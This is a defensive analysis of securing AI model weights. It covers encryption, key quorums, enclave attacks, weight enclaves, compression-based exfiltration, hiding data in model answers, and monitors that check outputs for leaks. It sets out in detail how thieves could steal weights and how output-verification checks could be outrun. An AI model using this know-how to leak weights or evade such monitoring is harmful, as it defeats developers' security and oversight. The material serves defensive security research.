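These figures also understate the overhead of protecting weights, because the researchers were trying instead to hide a user's question from the company that runs the model. In all four FHE systems, the company's server has the weights in readable form. Fan and colleagues say explicitly that their system does not protect the weights, and Ma and colleagues treat them as public by default. Some other systems do promise "model privacy", but Das and colleagues define this as hiding the weights from the customer, so a thief who broke into the company's server could still copy them.

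If a developer did the reverse, encrypting the weights and leaving the question readable, the results of the first table would be encrypted too, because they depend on the weights. From then on, the machine would have to multiply one encrypted number by another, which *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) singles out as especially computationally intensive.

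Storage would also be a problem. Jayashankar and colleagues converted the weights of Llama 3 8B into the format that FHE requires, and the result took up 112 terabytes even without encryption. They cut this to less than one terabyte by exploiting repeated patterns in the converted weights. Encryption makes data look random, so this compression would probably not work on encrypted weights.

An 8-billion-weight model is small compared with the largest commercial models, which have more than a trillion weights. The largest model in the systems that Das and colleagues reviewed had 13 billion. They projected that each token would take minutes to hours for a model with 70 billion.

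Today, a quorum can guard the release of a frontier model's decryption key, but this protects the weights only until the receiving machine decrypts them. After that, protection depends on the machine's own security, such as a secure enclave.

### How much faster would it have to be?

Model weights currently have to be decrypted before the model can run because computing on encrypted weights is too slow. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) can already run any model in principle, so a large enough speed-up would remove the need to decrypt the weights.

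On one H100, an encrypted prompt took about 3,000 times as long to process (You and colleagues) as an unencrypted one (Jayashankar and colleagues). On one B200, encryption slowed Jayashankar and colleagues' system by a factor of about 12,000. A developer willing to pay ten times the normal cost to keep its weights encrypted would therefore need FHE to become at least 300 times faster, and faster still to make up for encrypting the weights as well as the prompt.

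Few developers would pay ten times as much for FHE if they trusted hardware protection. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik et al., 2025) found that the protection built into NVIDIA's H100 chips reduced the amount of text a model could process by only 4–8%. To compete with that on price, FHE would have to cost little more than running the model without protection.

A 300-fold speedup is less remote than it sounds. *CryptoTensors* (2025) dismissed FHE as impractical because a model with about 100 million weights took several minutes per run. You et al. have since run BERT-base, which is about that size, in 4.9 seconds on eight H100s. On a single A100 it took them 24.6 seconds, a 24.5-fold speedup over the 602 seconds another team reported in 2025. Two more speedups of that size would together make it about 600 times faster.

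Further gains may not come as easily. Much of the recent progress came from software that makes better use of existing chips, and this source of gains is running out. Jayashankar and colleagues already keep their chips' processing units active 94% of the time during bootstrapping. Purpose-built chips may not help enough either. In simulations, the fastest design the team compared was only about four times as fast as their own system on eight B200s. The rest would have to come from better mathematics, and nobody can predict when that will happen.

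MOSAIC, a system described by Merbaum and colleagues, already comes closer to breaking the rule, although it still needs one trusted graphics chip. That chip passes most of its work to three untrusted ones, disguising the large multiplications to hide both the prompt and the model from them. MOSAIC runs a model with 72 billion weights at about half a second per token, which is slow but usable.

So most of the chips that run a model may not need its weights in readable form, which would leave the developer with fewer machines to defend. But an intruder who controlled the trusted chip could still undo the disguise, and the quorum would have no more control after admitting that chip than after releasing a decryption key. MOSAIC also adds noise to the calculation and does not check whether the untrusted chips have returned correct results.

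Some cheaper methods shuffle the numbers instead of encrypting them. Das and colleagues report that attackers have recovered weights from systems of this kind.

### Learning from the answers

Even a perfect way of running a model on split weights would leave a leak that signing keys do not have. An observer learns almost nothing about the key from a signature. In the Schnorr example, s was 6 and e was 7, which fits a key of 37 with k = 50, but also a key of 20 with k = 68. Every possible key fits with some value of k. In principle, the public values rule out all but one key, but finding it would mean reversing a calculation that nobody can practically reverse. A custodian can therefore safely publish millions of signatures, provided its software never repeats k.

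A model's answers reveal more than a key's signatures do, because a competitor can ask the model a large number of questions and train its own model to respond in the same way. This is called distillation. The competitor has to pay for the training and gets an imitation rather than a copy. But it never needs the weights, so a quorum that guards the decryption key can't prevent distillation.

US security agencies say this is happening on a large scale. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of collecting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024 (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...*, 2026). They said Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. They also said the companies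 sent their requests through resellers and shared subscriptions, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked them.

China has dismissed the accusations, as ABC News reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Outsiders also can't easily check the agencies' broadest claim, that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy, because they can't tell from a finished model which of its abilities came from another model's answers. Distillation itself is an established technique, which the agencies call legitimate and useful in research, so the disagreement is about who used it, on whose models and how much.

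The agencies recommend that American developers look for suspicious prompts and accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Developers would do all of this where the model receives requests, and encryption would not replace it. Jayashankar and colleagues' system does not address the theft of a model through its answers, since the customer has to receive them.

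Encryption could even make distillation harder to detect, because a developer that cannot read its users' questions cannot look for suspicious ones. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that private systems may make abuse harder to prevent, and suggest limiting how many requests a user can make and checking the answers where the system reveals them. A developer that wanted only to protect its weights could avoid this problem by leaving the questions readable.

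### Using a secret without stealing it

The Binance theft suggests an objection to the concern about keeping weights split. By the company's account, nobody ever assembled the key to its hot wallet, yet thieves still took the money, so splitting the key kept it secret but didn't prevent its misuse. If splitting did so little for Binance, an AI developer may not lose much by being unable to run a model on split weights.

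The objection is right about unauthorized use. An intruder who took over the software that sends requests to a model could query it even if its weights were spread over a hundred servers. The intruder could then use the model for harm or collect its answers for distillation. An AI developer therefore needs checks on requests for the same reason that Binance did.

But brief use of the secret is worth much less to someone attacking an AI developer than to someone attacking a custodian. Binance's attackers took about $4.7 billion in roughly 20 minutes, and the company could not simply reverse the transfers. An intruder with 20 minutes of access to a model gets only 20 minutes of answers, whereas someone who steals the weights can keep running the model after the developer cuts off access. Keeping the secret split during use would therefore be worth more to an AI developer than to a custodian,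 but at present it is practical only for the custodian.

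## What protects the weights after the quorum has released them?

After a quorum releases the decryption key, two protections remain. A secure enclave should stop the rest of the machine from reading the weights, and a limit on outbound data should stop anyone who does read them from sending them out. Researchers have broken several kinds of enclave since 2025, so a developer cannot rely on the enclave alone.

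### Releasing the key to a machine that proves what it runs

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a key management service can release a key only to an approved enclave. The same procedure works with a quorum if each holder releases their share of the key only to an approved enclave. With a 3-of-5 split, for example, the enclave needs shares from three of the five holders to reconstruct the key.

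1. The machine loads the enclave program, and the processor calculates a fingerprint of it, a number that changes if any of the code changes. The developer has to trust the program and the computers that built it. Attestation shows which code is running, not whether that code is safe, so a program that leaked weights would pass if an intruder had added the leak before the developer approved the fingerprint.
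2. The program generates a fresh pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the enclave has the private key that decrypts it. The processor then signs a document containing the fingerprint and the public key. At this point everyone depends on the chip's manufacturer and on the secrecy of the signing key inside the chip.
3. Each holder checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint on a list of approved programs. With NVIDIA's Blackwell chips there are two reports to check, one from the main processor's enclave and one from the graphics chip, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The holders have to trust their checking software and keep the list current. If nobody removes an old program with a known flaw, an attacker can start that program and ask for the key.
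4. Each holder who agrees encrypts a share with the enclave's public key and sends it. Software outside the enclave carries these messages and must not be able to read them. That is why the processor signs the public key. Otherwise the software could substitute a key of its own.
5. With three shares, the enclave rebuilds the decryption key, decrypts the weights and passes them to the graphics chips over an encrypted connection. From then on, the developer depends on the isolation built into the processor and the chips. It also depends on the enclave program having no bug that a malicious request could exploit.

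The quorum removes one weakness of a single key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that if a developer keeps its key with a cloud provider, an intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account can edit the access rules and decrypt the weights without an enclave. With a split key, the intruder would have to take over accounts at three key holders, unless the holders all depend on the same account, as Multichain's servers did.

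The holders can also avoid ever rebuilding the master key they share. Developers often encrypt a file with one key and then encrypt that key with a master key. *Performance and Security of TEE-Based Threshold Cryptography* (2026) describes threshold decryption, which could let the holders decrypt the file's key together without the master key ever existing in one piece, as in MPC signing. An enclave that leaked the file's key would then expose only that file instead of everything under the master key. But the weights in that file would still be readable in memory.

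A larger quorum does not protect against a forged attestation. All five holders check a signature from the same manufacturer, so a forgery that fools one of them will probably fool the rest, much as one altered website fooled all three signers at Bybit.

### How researchers have broken enclaves

Someone with physical access to a server can forge its attestations cheaply. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) describes a device, built for under $1,000, that records the data passing between a server's processor and its memory. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The processor encrypts this data, but it encrypts repeated data the same way each time, and the team used the resulting patterns to recover the key that signs an Intel server's attestations. They could then sign false reports for programs running without any protection. They also passed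 NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a report from a different computer.

The NVIDIA result reflects how current chips work. Thiergart and colleagues note in their draft SL5 standard that Blackwell relies on the main processor's enclave to isolate memory and verify code, so breaking that enclave also weakens the graphics chip's protection. They add that commercial manufacturers do not design against physical attacks.

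The manufacturers' replies confirm this. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no countermeasures because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP, its enclave technology for servers. Intel likewise keeps its earlier position in *TEE.fail* (2025). SecurityWeek reported that both companies had responded the same way to WireTap and Battering RAM, two earlier attacks on an older type of memory. Intel told Chuang's team that a software update could not fix the encryption in existing processors.

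This position is fairly reasonable for a developer with its own guarded data centre, since a thief would have to get into the building and attach a device to a server. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail in a real attack. The exclusion matters more to a developer that rents its machines, because the provider's staff have physical access to them.

Research from 2026 makes the manufacturers' answer less reassuring. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a physical attack in which a small board that someone can install in minutes makes a server silently discard new data and keep using old data. Three other projects needed no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) attacks EPYC Milan, an older AMD server processor, and extracts a root secret that its attestation relies on. *Mior* (2026) lets a malicious hypervisor,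 the software that runs several virtual machines on one server, read and change protected memory. *SKYFALL* lets privileged software recover data from inside AMD processors.

| Work | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues | A device attached to the server | An Intel attestation key; signing keys from an AMD enclave |
| De Meulemeester and colleagues | A device attached to the server | Interference with Intel and AMD enclaves; forged Intel attestations |
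| *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* | Software only | The root secret of an older AMD processor |
| *Mior* | Control of the hypervisor | Access to AMD enclave memory; forged attestations |
| *SKYFALL* | Privileged software on the server | Data from AMD enclaves |

The last two attacks are the most troubling for AI developers because an intruder who controls a server's software can carry them out, and enclaves are meant to keep such intruders out. AMD cannot dismiss these attacks as physical, and it has registered SKYFALL as a vulnerability.

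Even a genuine attestation doesn't show where the machine is. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led a study of a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) says the researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine. The flaw affected Meta's system for processing private WhatsApp data.

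One remedy is to accept only processors that the developer knows are in a secure building. Chuang and colleagues report that some blockchain services have begun to do this. The holders of a weight key could also keep a list of approved processors. A thief with a signing key from another server would then fail the check, though an intruder already inside a listed server might still pass it.

### Scrambling the weights in memory

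Even an intact enclave leaves the weights readable in the graphics chips' memory. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that the hardware controls who may read this memory but does not encrypt it, because encryption would slow the chip too much. A thief who reads the memory directly can therefore copy the weights. Most servers run without an enclave, and on those a thief can also tap the unencrypted connection through which the weights arrive.

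Ordinary software makes the copy easy to use because it loads a model's layers in order and keeps each one mostly in a continuous block. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters their pieces across the chip's memory, while the server keeps a map so that the model still runs normally. CloakLM also sends meaningless traffic over the connection to slow down anyone reading the memory through it.

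Jain's team first took a memory dump from an unprotected server and rebuilt 11 GB of a model in about eight hours. With CloakLM running, they could not rebuild even 64 MB in that time. The extra traffic increased the time to extract 48 GB from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

The protection adds little overhead. The team measured no slowdown in the model's answers. Each reshuffle takes about 1.5 seconds per chip. Loading takes 9.1 seconds longer for a model with 8 billion weights and 35.5 seconds longer for one with 30 billion.

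These results depend on how the attacker tries to rebuild the model. Jain's team tried possible orders for the pieces until the model gave a known correct answer. CloakLM leaves the numbers within each piece unchanged, so a better attacker might find statistical clues about which pieces belong together. The team also simulated the tap on the connection and tested it on a small network of the type used for images, a far simpler target than a language model.

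CloakLM depends on the server's operating system and hypervisor being secure, because an intruder who controlled either could read the map. It would therefore offer no protection against an attacker like the one in *Mior*. Jain and colleagues say they aim to make theft harder, not impossible, and they present CloakLM as an addition to enclaves.

### Keeping the weights inside one building

The SL5 draft goes further by limiting what a thief can do after reading the weights. Thiergart and colleagues place every system that needs direct access to the weights in a "weight enclave", which is a small isolated network of machines, not a protected area of a processor. The enclave sits within a larger network that has no outside connection, in rooms built to standards for handling classified information.

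Only code that has passed testing and carries an approved signature may run in a weight enclave. Programmers cannot work there interactively the way they would on an ordinary research machine, but they can try unreviewed code in confined environments elsewhere on the network.

An intruder could still leak weights by running signed operations in sequence. For example, one approved operation might copy data into a buffer and another might send the buffer's contents to a different machine. Thiergart and colleagues say current chips have no mechanism to prevent this. They suggest that the hardware could check the whole sequence of operations, or that developers could merge operations into larger units and verify that none of them can leak the weights, alone or together.

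Each weight enclave must fit in one physical facility. A developer may have several but may not connect them directly over a network. Hardware limits how much data can leave each one, and anything larger has to travel on encrypted disks. A quorum could help here, since the disks' decryption key could stay split until the disks reached the right building.

These rules would be a serious burden for a company that trains one model across several data centres, because the sites normally exchange large amounts of data throughout training. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this kind of training might become impossible. They mention carrying updates between sites on disks once a day as a speculative alternative.

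Unlike most other defences, the outbound limit works even if nobody notices the intruder. But it does not stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, so the draft also requires two authorised people to be in the rooms at all times.

### How long would a copy take?

Suppose a model's weights fill a 1 TB file and the hardware lets 100 GB leave each day. A thief who could use the entire allowance would need ten days to copy the file. If the thief first compressed it tenfold, one day would be enough.

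Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, investigated how far a thief could compress a model. Companies compress models to run them more cheaply, but their versions must stay fast and accurate, while a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with further training. Brown's team compressed two small Qwen models from Alibaba, trained them again and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

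| Model | Bits per weight after compression | MMLU score after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | Uncompressed | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | Uncompressed | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 48.5% |

At 1.15 bits per weight, the smaller model lost only 1.6 percentage points. The paper calls this sixteenfold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to fourteenfold. The repair used a billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of the original model's training data.

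The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 1.5 bits. But the team repaired it with only 50 million tokens, a twentieth as many as they used for the smaller model, so the result doesn't show that large models are harder to compress. Brown and colleagues suspect that they are easier to compress. They estimate that Llama 3 70B might tolerate 160-fold compression, but they base this on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and did not test whether the model still worked. A limit therefore shouldn't depend on whether the figure is right.

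Compression may help a thief less if the developer has already compressed the file. If each weight in the 1 TB file takes 4 bits, for example, reducing each weight to 1.15 bits shrinks the file only about 3.5-fold. Copying the smaller file at 100 GB a day would take nearly three days.

Brown and colleagues also modelled a theft from a public service. Their thief controls 200,000 customer accounts and hides data in the model's replies, using a tenth of each reply. The time needed is

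T = (M × c) / (E × N × s),

where M is the size of the model, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the data sent to each account per day, N is the number of accounts and s is the hidden fraction of each reply. For a 3.6 TB model, their assumptions give these times:

| Daily replies to each account | Uncompressed | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
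| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |

Speech and image outputs matter as much as compression because they give the thief far more data in which to hide the weights. A developer could reduce this risk by generating speech on separate machines, so that only text has to leave the machines that hold the weights.

The 32-fold figure exceeds anything the team tested on the Qwen models. The chance of getting caught is even less certain. At the assumed detection rate of 0.1% a day, the thief in the text-only case has an 83% chance of finishing a compressed copy in 188 days, but at 1% a day that chance falls to 15%.

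Thiergart and colleagues do not specify the actual limits. They assume that a model is much larger than the output its users need, and say a developer must find other controls where this is not true.

The assumption is reasonable for internal use. A developer would have to cap outbound data at about 274 MB a day for a 1 TB file, compressed tenfold, to take a year to copy. That cap would allow about 9,000 people to receive ten pages of text each day. A company could serve more people under the same cap by sending out only final answers and keeping the model's intermediate reasoning inside.

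The assumption fails for a popular public service. Brown and colleagues use the example of 100 million daily users. Ten pages for each user would total 3 TB a day, nearly the size of the model. Compressing the text and dividing users among many sites with separate limits would both help, but a thief who broke into several sites could copy a different part of the weights from each. The SL5 draft avoids this problem because its network has no public service.

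Brown and colleagues tried using extra training to make weights harder to compress, but this increased the compressed size by only 3–10%. They also considered changing the weights at regular intervals, without altering the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days would not fit together. A thief can partly undo these changes, although the team found this much harder for a whole model than for one layer.

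The paper favours a hidden mark in the weights that records when and where each copy was used. The mark takes about a tenth of a second to add, and it survived a short period of further training. The team did not test whether a thief could remove it deliberately. The mark does not slow a theft, but it could help a developer identify a stolen copy and find out which site leaked it.

### Is there a cold storage for weights?

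Because money is divisible, a custodian can limit how much of it is online, an option that an AI developer lacks with model weights. Suppose an exchange holds $100 million for its customers and rarely pays out more than $5 million a day. It can keep $5 million in a hot wallet and the rest in cold storage, so a thief who takes over the hot wallet gets at most $5 million. The amount online can still be large, as Binance's losses showed.

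A model's weights cannot be divided in this way, because each installation that serves the model needs all of them. A developer with ten installations has ten complete copies online, and a thief who steals any one of them has the whole model.

Some arrangements reduce this difference. Large models are too big for a single chip, so a 1 TB model might be split across eight chips, with 125 GB on each. A thief who could read only one chip would get an eighth of the model, which is worth far less than the whole. But the eight chips usually share a server and the same administrators, so an intruder who controls the server can probably reach them all. The developer could put the parts under separate control, but the chips must exchange data for every token, and placing them far apart would slow the model down.

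Using fewer sites also helps. In a report on protecting research ideas, RAND says that a developer can centralise weights on secured servers, whereas ideas spread through documents and conversations. A company with two sites can guard each one better than a company with fifty, and it has fewer employees and landlords to trust. But each site would still hold the whole model. Jain and colleagues also note that companies spread their models across many data centres, often rented ones, to meet demand.

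A developer can put an unreleased model into something very close to cold storage by encrypting the file, keeping it offline, splitting the key and leaving no readable copy on any machine. This works for old models and models awaiting a release decision, but only while nobody is using them. Thiergart and colleagues expect the most valuable models to create value increasingly through research inside the company. Such a model might run all day even if it is never made available to the public.

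Pattern Labs and Anthropic use "cold" more narrowly, for a key service that stays offline except when an enclave has to decrypt the weights. They suggest this for especially risky models. It protects the key between uses, but not the weights on a machine that is already running. A machine that restarts at night may also have to wait for someone to reconnect the service.

The closest equivalent to a hot wallet may be a weaker model. A developer could offer that model to the public and keep its strongest one in a weight enclave, so that a thief who broke into the public service could take only the weaker model. The SL5 draft suggests a similar division for research, in which the strongest model plans experiments and less capable models outside the weight enclave carry them out. But unlike coins, which keep their value in cold storage, a model is useful only when it runs. The developer would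 have to give up the income from selling access to its best model and still protect that model while its own staff used it.

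## Would anyone notice that weights had been stolen?

A developer would probably not notice a careful theft of weights unless it caught the thief copying the file. Cryptocurrency custodians can detect theft more easily because a thief has to move their coins on a public ledger. Even so, some have taken days or years to notice a theft, because the ledger records transfers but not whether the owner authorized them.

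A theft involves an intrusion into the victim's systems, the taking itself, and the victim's discovery that nobody authorised it. These events can be months apart. A public ledger records only the taking. The intrusion happens on private computers, and to discover the theft, someone has to compare the ledger with what the owner intended.

### How quickly custodians noticed

The fastest reported alert came from Blockaid, which sells blockchain monitoring, during the Binance theft. According to FintecDaily's *深度复盘币安 55 亿美元被盗案* (2026), a Chinese translation of Blockaid's report, its software raised the alarm 1 minute 55 seconds after the attackers emptied the Binance 14 wallet. The software had no access to Binance's systems and reacted only to public ledger activity, such as a huge payment to an address with no history.

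Blockaid timed its alert from 20:24 UTC, when that wallet was emptied. Binance dates the compromise to 20:05, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Probes Wider Breach After Estimated $6.3 Billion Theft* (2026). The alert therefore came about 21 minutes into the theft, after much of the money had gone. An earlier warning was possible, because the attackers' standing approval was on the ledger for 3 minutes 24 seconds before they used it.

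The ledger did not reliably show how the intrusion happened. Within 11 minutes, Blockaid's software classified it as a leak of the wallet's key, which was probably wrong.

The public also took longer than two minutes to learn that this was a theft. At 22:35 UTC, *Binance Pauses Withdrawals Amid Potential Security Investigation* (Brooks, 2026) still described conflicting reports about a possible hack.

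Binance had missed most of the intrusion that led to the theft. It caught the tampered download in June, but AsiaOne's summary of the company's report, *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), mentions no alarm between then and the theft. The attackers apparently controlled two wallet developers' systems for nine days before they moved any coins.

The table compares Binance with other thefts.

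| Theft | Time until the victim noticed | Time until the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| Mt. Gox, 2011–2013 | Up to years | Until February 2014 |
| LuBian, December 2020 | At most three days | More than four and a half years |
| Ronin, March 2022 | Six days | Six days |
| Harmony, June 2022 | Less than a day | About a day |
| Multichain, July 2023 | Less than a day | Less than a day |
| Bybit, February 2025 | Less than two hours | Less than two hours |
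| Binance, October 2026 | Minutes | Hours |

Sky Mavis discovered the Ronin theft only because a customer could not withdraw 5,000 ether. A program that compared the coins in the bridge's wallet with the tokens issued against them would have revealed the shortfall at once.

Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange that once handled most of the world's bitcoin trading, took far longer. WizSec, a group of independent investigators, later concluded that a thief had copied the exchange's hot-wallet keys in 2011 and drained roughly 630,000 bitcoin by mid-2013. The exchange's software wrongly recorded some of the thief's transfers as customer deposits. Mt. Gox announced its losses when it went bankrupt in February 2014.

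LuBian, a Chinese company that pooled computers to earn new bitcoin, noticed its loss quickly but never announced it. Arkham (2025), a company that analyses blockchains, found that someone had apparently taken 127,426 bitcoin on 28 December 2020, more than 90% of what LuBian held. Three days later, LuBian moved its remaining coins to new wallets. It also used 1,516 transactions to send the thief messages asking for the money back. The transfers and messages were all visible on the public ledger, yet nobody reported the theft until Arkham did in August 2025. DL News's statement that the theft went unnoticed for more than four years is therefore true only of outsiders.

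So thefts on a blockchain are not always noticed immediately. But the ledger does guarantee a permanent record, and Arkham used it to reconstruct a theft that the victim had not disclosed.

### Why a copy leaves less to notice

A custodian that misses a theft on the ledger will eventually find out when it runs short of coins, as Mt. Gox did. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, so a developer can't discover the theft this way.

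Outsiders cannot raise the alarm either, because the weights travel over private networks or on a disk. A network provider might see a large encrypted transfer, but AI developers make those routinely. The only useful records are usually the developer's own, and an intruder may be able to alter them.

Someone who steals weights also has less reason to reveal the theft than someone who steals cryptocurrency, who has to move it to spend it. A government that stole weights could run the model on its own computers for years. It would have good reason to keep quiet, since a developer that learned of the theft might fix the vulnerability before the next model was ready.

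Developers may keep quiet too. In early 2023 an intruder got into an internal discussion forum at OpenAI and copied details of the company's technology, though reportedly not its models. Executives told the staff that April, but the public didn't find out until *The New York Times* reported it in July 2024.

### The leaks that became public

The best-known weight leaks came to light because someone posted the weights online. In February 2023 Meta began giving its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later a download link appeared on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of one of Mistral's models. Mistral's chief executive then confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked an older model.

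The Meta and Mistral leaks both probably began with someone who was allowed to have the file, so an alarm on either company's servers would have had nothing to detect. If the same people had passed the files privately to one buyer, the developers might still not know.

An outside break-in came to light in the same way. In October 2022 intruders copied files from NovelAI, a small company that offers story-writing and image models. Its image models, which were not frontier models, soon circulated online.

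As of early December 2026, no developer or government has publicly confirmed that an outsider broke in and stole a frontier model's weights. The closest official warning came in September, from three US agencies, and was about Chinese companies. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), it concerned distillation of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, not stolen files.

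This is slight evidence that those companies do not have the weights, since a company that had them would have less need for distillation. We can infer little from it about intelligence services, which might not share a stolen model with commercial firms.

### Logs that an intruder cannot quietly rewrite

A developer can build a private substitute for part of the ledger. Each time the key holders release the decryption key, they record which machine received it, when, and who approved the release. Each entry also includes a fingerprint calculated from the previous entry. If an intruder deletes or edits an entry, the fingerprints that follow no longer match, and anyone who kept a recent fingerprint can detect the change.

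With a 3-of-5 quorum, each holder can keep a separate log. Every release then leaves entries in at least three logs, and an intruder has to falsify all of them to hide it. The developer can also check the logs against its own plans. If engineers started 40 machines last week but the logs show 41 releases, someone needs to explain the extra one.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, suggest similar records for models and their answers. A server would check a model's fingerprint against the record each time it loaded the model. Other systems would keep the fingerprints they had seen and periodically check that the record still contained them, so an intruder would have to compromise many systems at once.

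These logs protect an entry only after it has been written, so an intruder who controls the software that writes the log can enter something false from the start. The logs also don't record a theft that follows a proper release of the key. They might show that a machine received the key on Monday, but not that someone copied the weights from its memory on Thursday.

The developer has to account for outbound data to catch that copying. Suppose its answers to customers total 300 GB in a day, but network equipment outside the intruder's control counts 420 GB leaving the building. The developer then has to explain the other 120 GB. Rinberg and colleagues go further and assume that no message may leave unless it answers a recorded request, so a thief would have to hide the weights inside the answers.

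### Checking the answers for hidden data

Rinberg's team, which includes a researcher at Anthropic, designed a check for this kind of theft. The check relies on how a language model selects each word.

At each step the model gives every next token a probability, and the software draws one using a random number. Suppose the model gives "cat" 50%, "dog" 30% and "horse" 20%. The software can assign "cat" the range from 0 to 0.5, "dog" 0.5 to 0.8 and "horse" 0.8 to 1. If the random number is 0.62, the next token is "dog". The random numbers come from a starting number called a seed, so anyone with the same weights, prompt and seed can repeat the draw.

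A thief who controls the server could ignore the draw and write "cat" for a 0 and "dog" for a 1. The text would still read naturally, and an accomplice posing as a customer could decode it. A second server that repeated the draw would detect the switch, because it would get "dog" where the answer said "cat".

Even two honest servers will sometimes disagree, because computers round their results and the rounding depends partly on how many requests a chip is handling at once. If the random number is 0.4999, a tiny difference in the probabilities can turn "cat" into "dog". A thief can then choose either word without standing out, and so hide one bit. In the team's experiments, only about 2% of tokens allowed this choice.

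The full system has three steps:

1. The server that passes answers to customers records each prompt, answer and seed, and the version of the model.
2. An isolated verification server checks a random sample. It reads the finished answer in one pass instead of writing it again, which uses the chips roughly three to five times as efficiently.
3. Security staff investigate answers that differ too much from what the model should have written.

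For each token, the verification server estimates how likely an honest server would have been to choose it. On the largest model tested, about 0.1% of honestly chosen tokens received the worst possible score, so the team also checked how highly the model ranked each token. In the main results, a low-scoring token outside the top eight counts as dangerous, while one inside the top eight is only suspicious, because a choice among eight tokens can carry at most three bits of information.

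The team tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest, the check cut the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5%. That would slow the thief more than 200-fold without slowing the model for customers. A service that sends out 1,000 GB a day could leak a 1 TB model in about a day without the check, but the leak would take more than 200 days with it.

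The paper's summary gives a false-positive rate below 10⁻², or 1%, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻² percent, or 0.01%. A developer that checks 100 million tokens a day would get up to a million false alarms at the first rate and about 10,000 at the second. Staff could not review each one in either case, so the developer would have to combine the scores by customer, machine or over time. Rinberg and colleagues leave that choice to the developer.

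They calculated the most that any thief could send while choosing only tokens the check would accept. They did not stage thefts and count how many they caught, so they also give no detection rate. This limit is stronger than a test against a few known tricks, but it does not show how soon the staff would recognise a thief who exceeded it.

If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a developer would need to sample 460 answers at random to have a 99% chance of including at least one that does. To have a 99% chance of including at least 100, the developer would need to sample 12,460.

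The 200 days would also fall to 20 if the thief compressed the file tenfold before sending it.

A thief who can finish before anyone responds might not mind being noticed. Binance's attackers made little effort to hide their transfers but moved faster than the company could respond. Rinberg and colleagues describe a similar attack on weights, in which 10,000 servers each leak one ten-thousandth of the model. For a 1 TB file, that is only 100 MB per server, and a check that runs an hour later would be too late to stop the theft. They suggest that a developer could hold back the model's answers until they pass the check, which would presumably make customers wait.

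The guarantee also requires that the intruder cannot control the verification server, falsify the records, predict which answers the server will check or influence the random numbers. The check covers only the answers, so it would not detect someone carrying the weights out on a disk. The team tested only ordinary text generation. Many companies speed up their service by using a small model to draft tokens that the large one accepts or rejects, and some versions of this would let a thief hide more data in the answers.

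Even so, the check lets an AI developer routinely compare what left the system with what should have left it, which is close to what Sky Mavis lacked. It can also find ordinary software faults, so a developer has a reason to run it even if no one ever tries to steal the weights.

### Recognising a stolen model

If the developer misses the copying, it may still recognise the model later if it trained the model before release to give odd answers to a few secret questions. If an unrelated model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching each answer, and the questions were independent, it would have a one-in-a-billion chance of matching all the answers to three questions.

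The questions have to stay secret so that a model distilled from the original's public answers is unlikely to have learned the responses. The test could then help the developer distinguish copied weights from a distilled model. The developer can run it by querying the suspected model, without access to the weights file. A thief might still remove the responses by training the model further, or block questions that look strange.

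This method can expose a company that sells access to a stolen model, but it is useless against a thief who never lets outsiders use the model. An intelligence service would probably be that careful.

### What developers have to report

California and the European Union both have rules on reporting weight theft, but they cover different cases.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovered a theft by a foreign government would not have to report it under this requirement if the theft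 had injured no one.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is stricter on this point. It is voluntary, and its security chapter applies to signatories whose models pose what EU law calls systemic risk. They promise to send the EU's AI Office a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights, within five days of becoming aware of it, even if nobody has been hurt.

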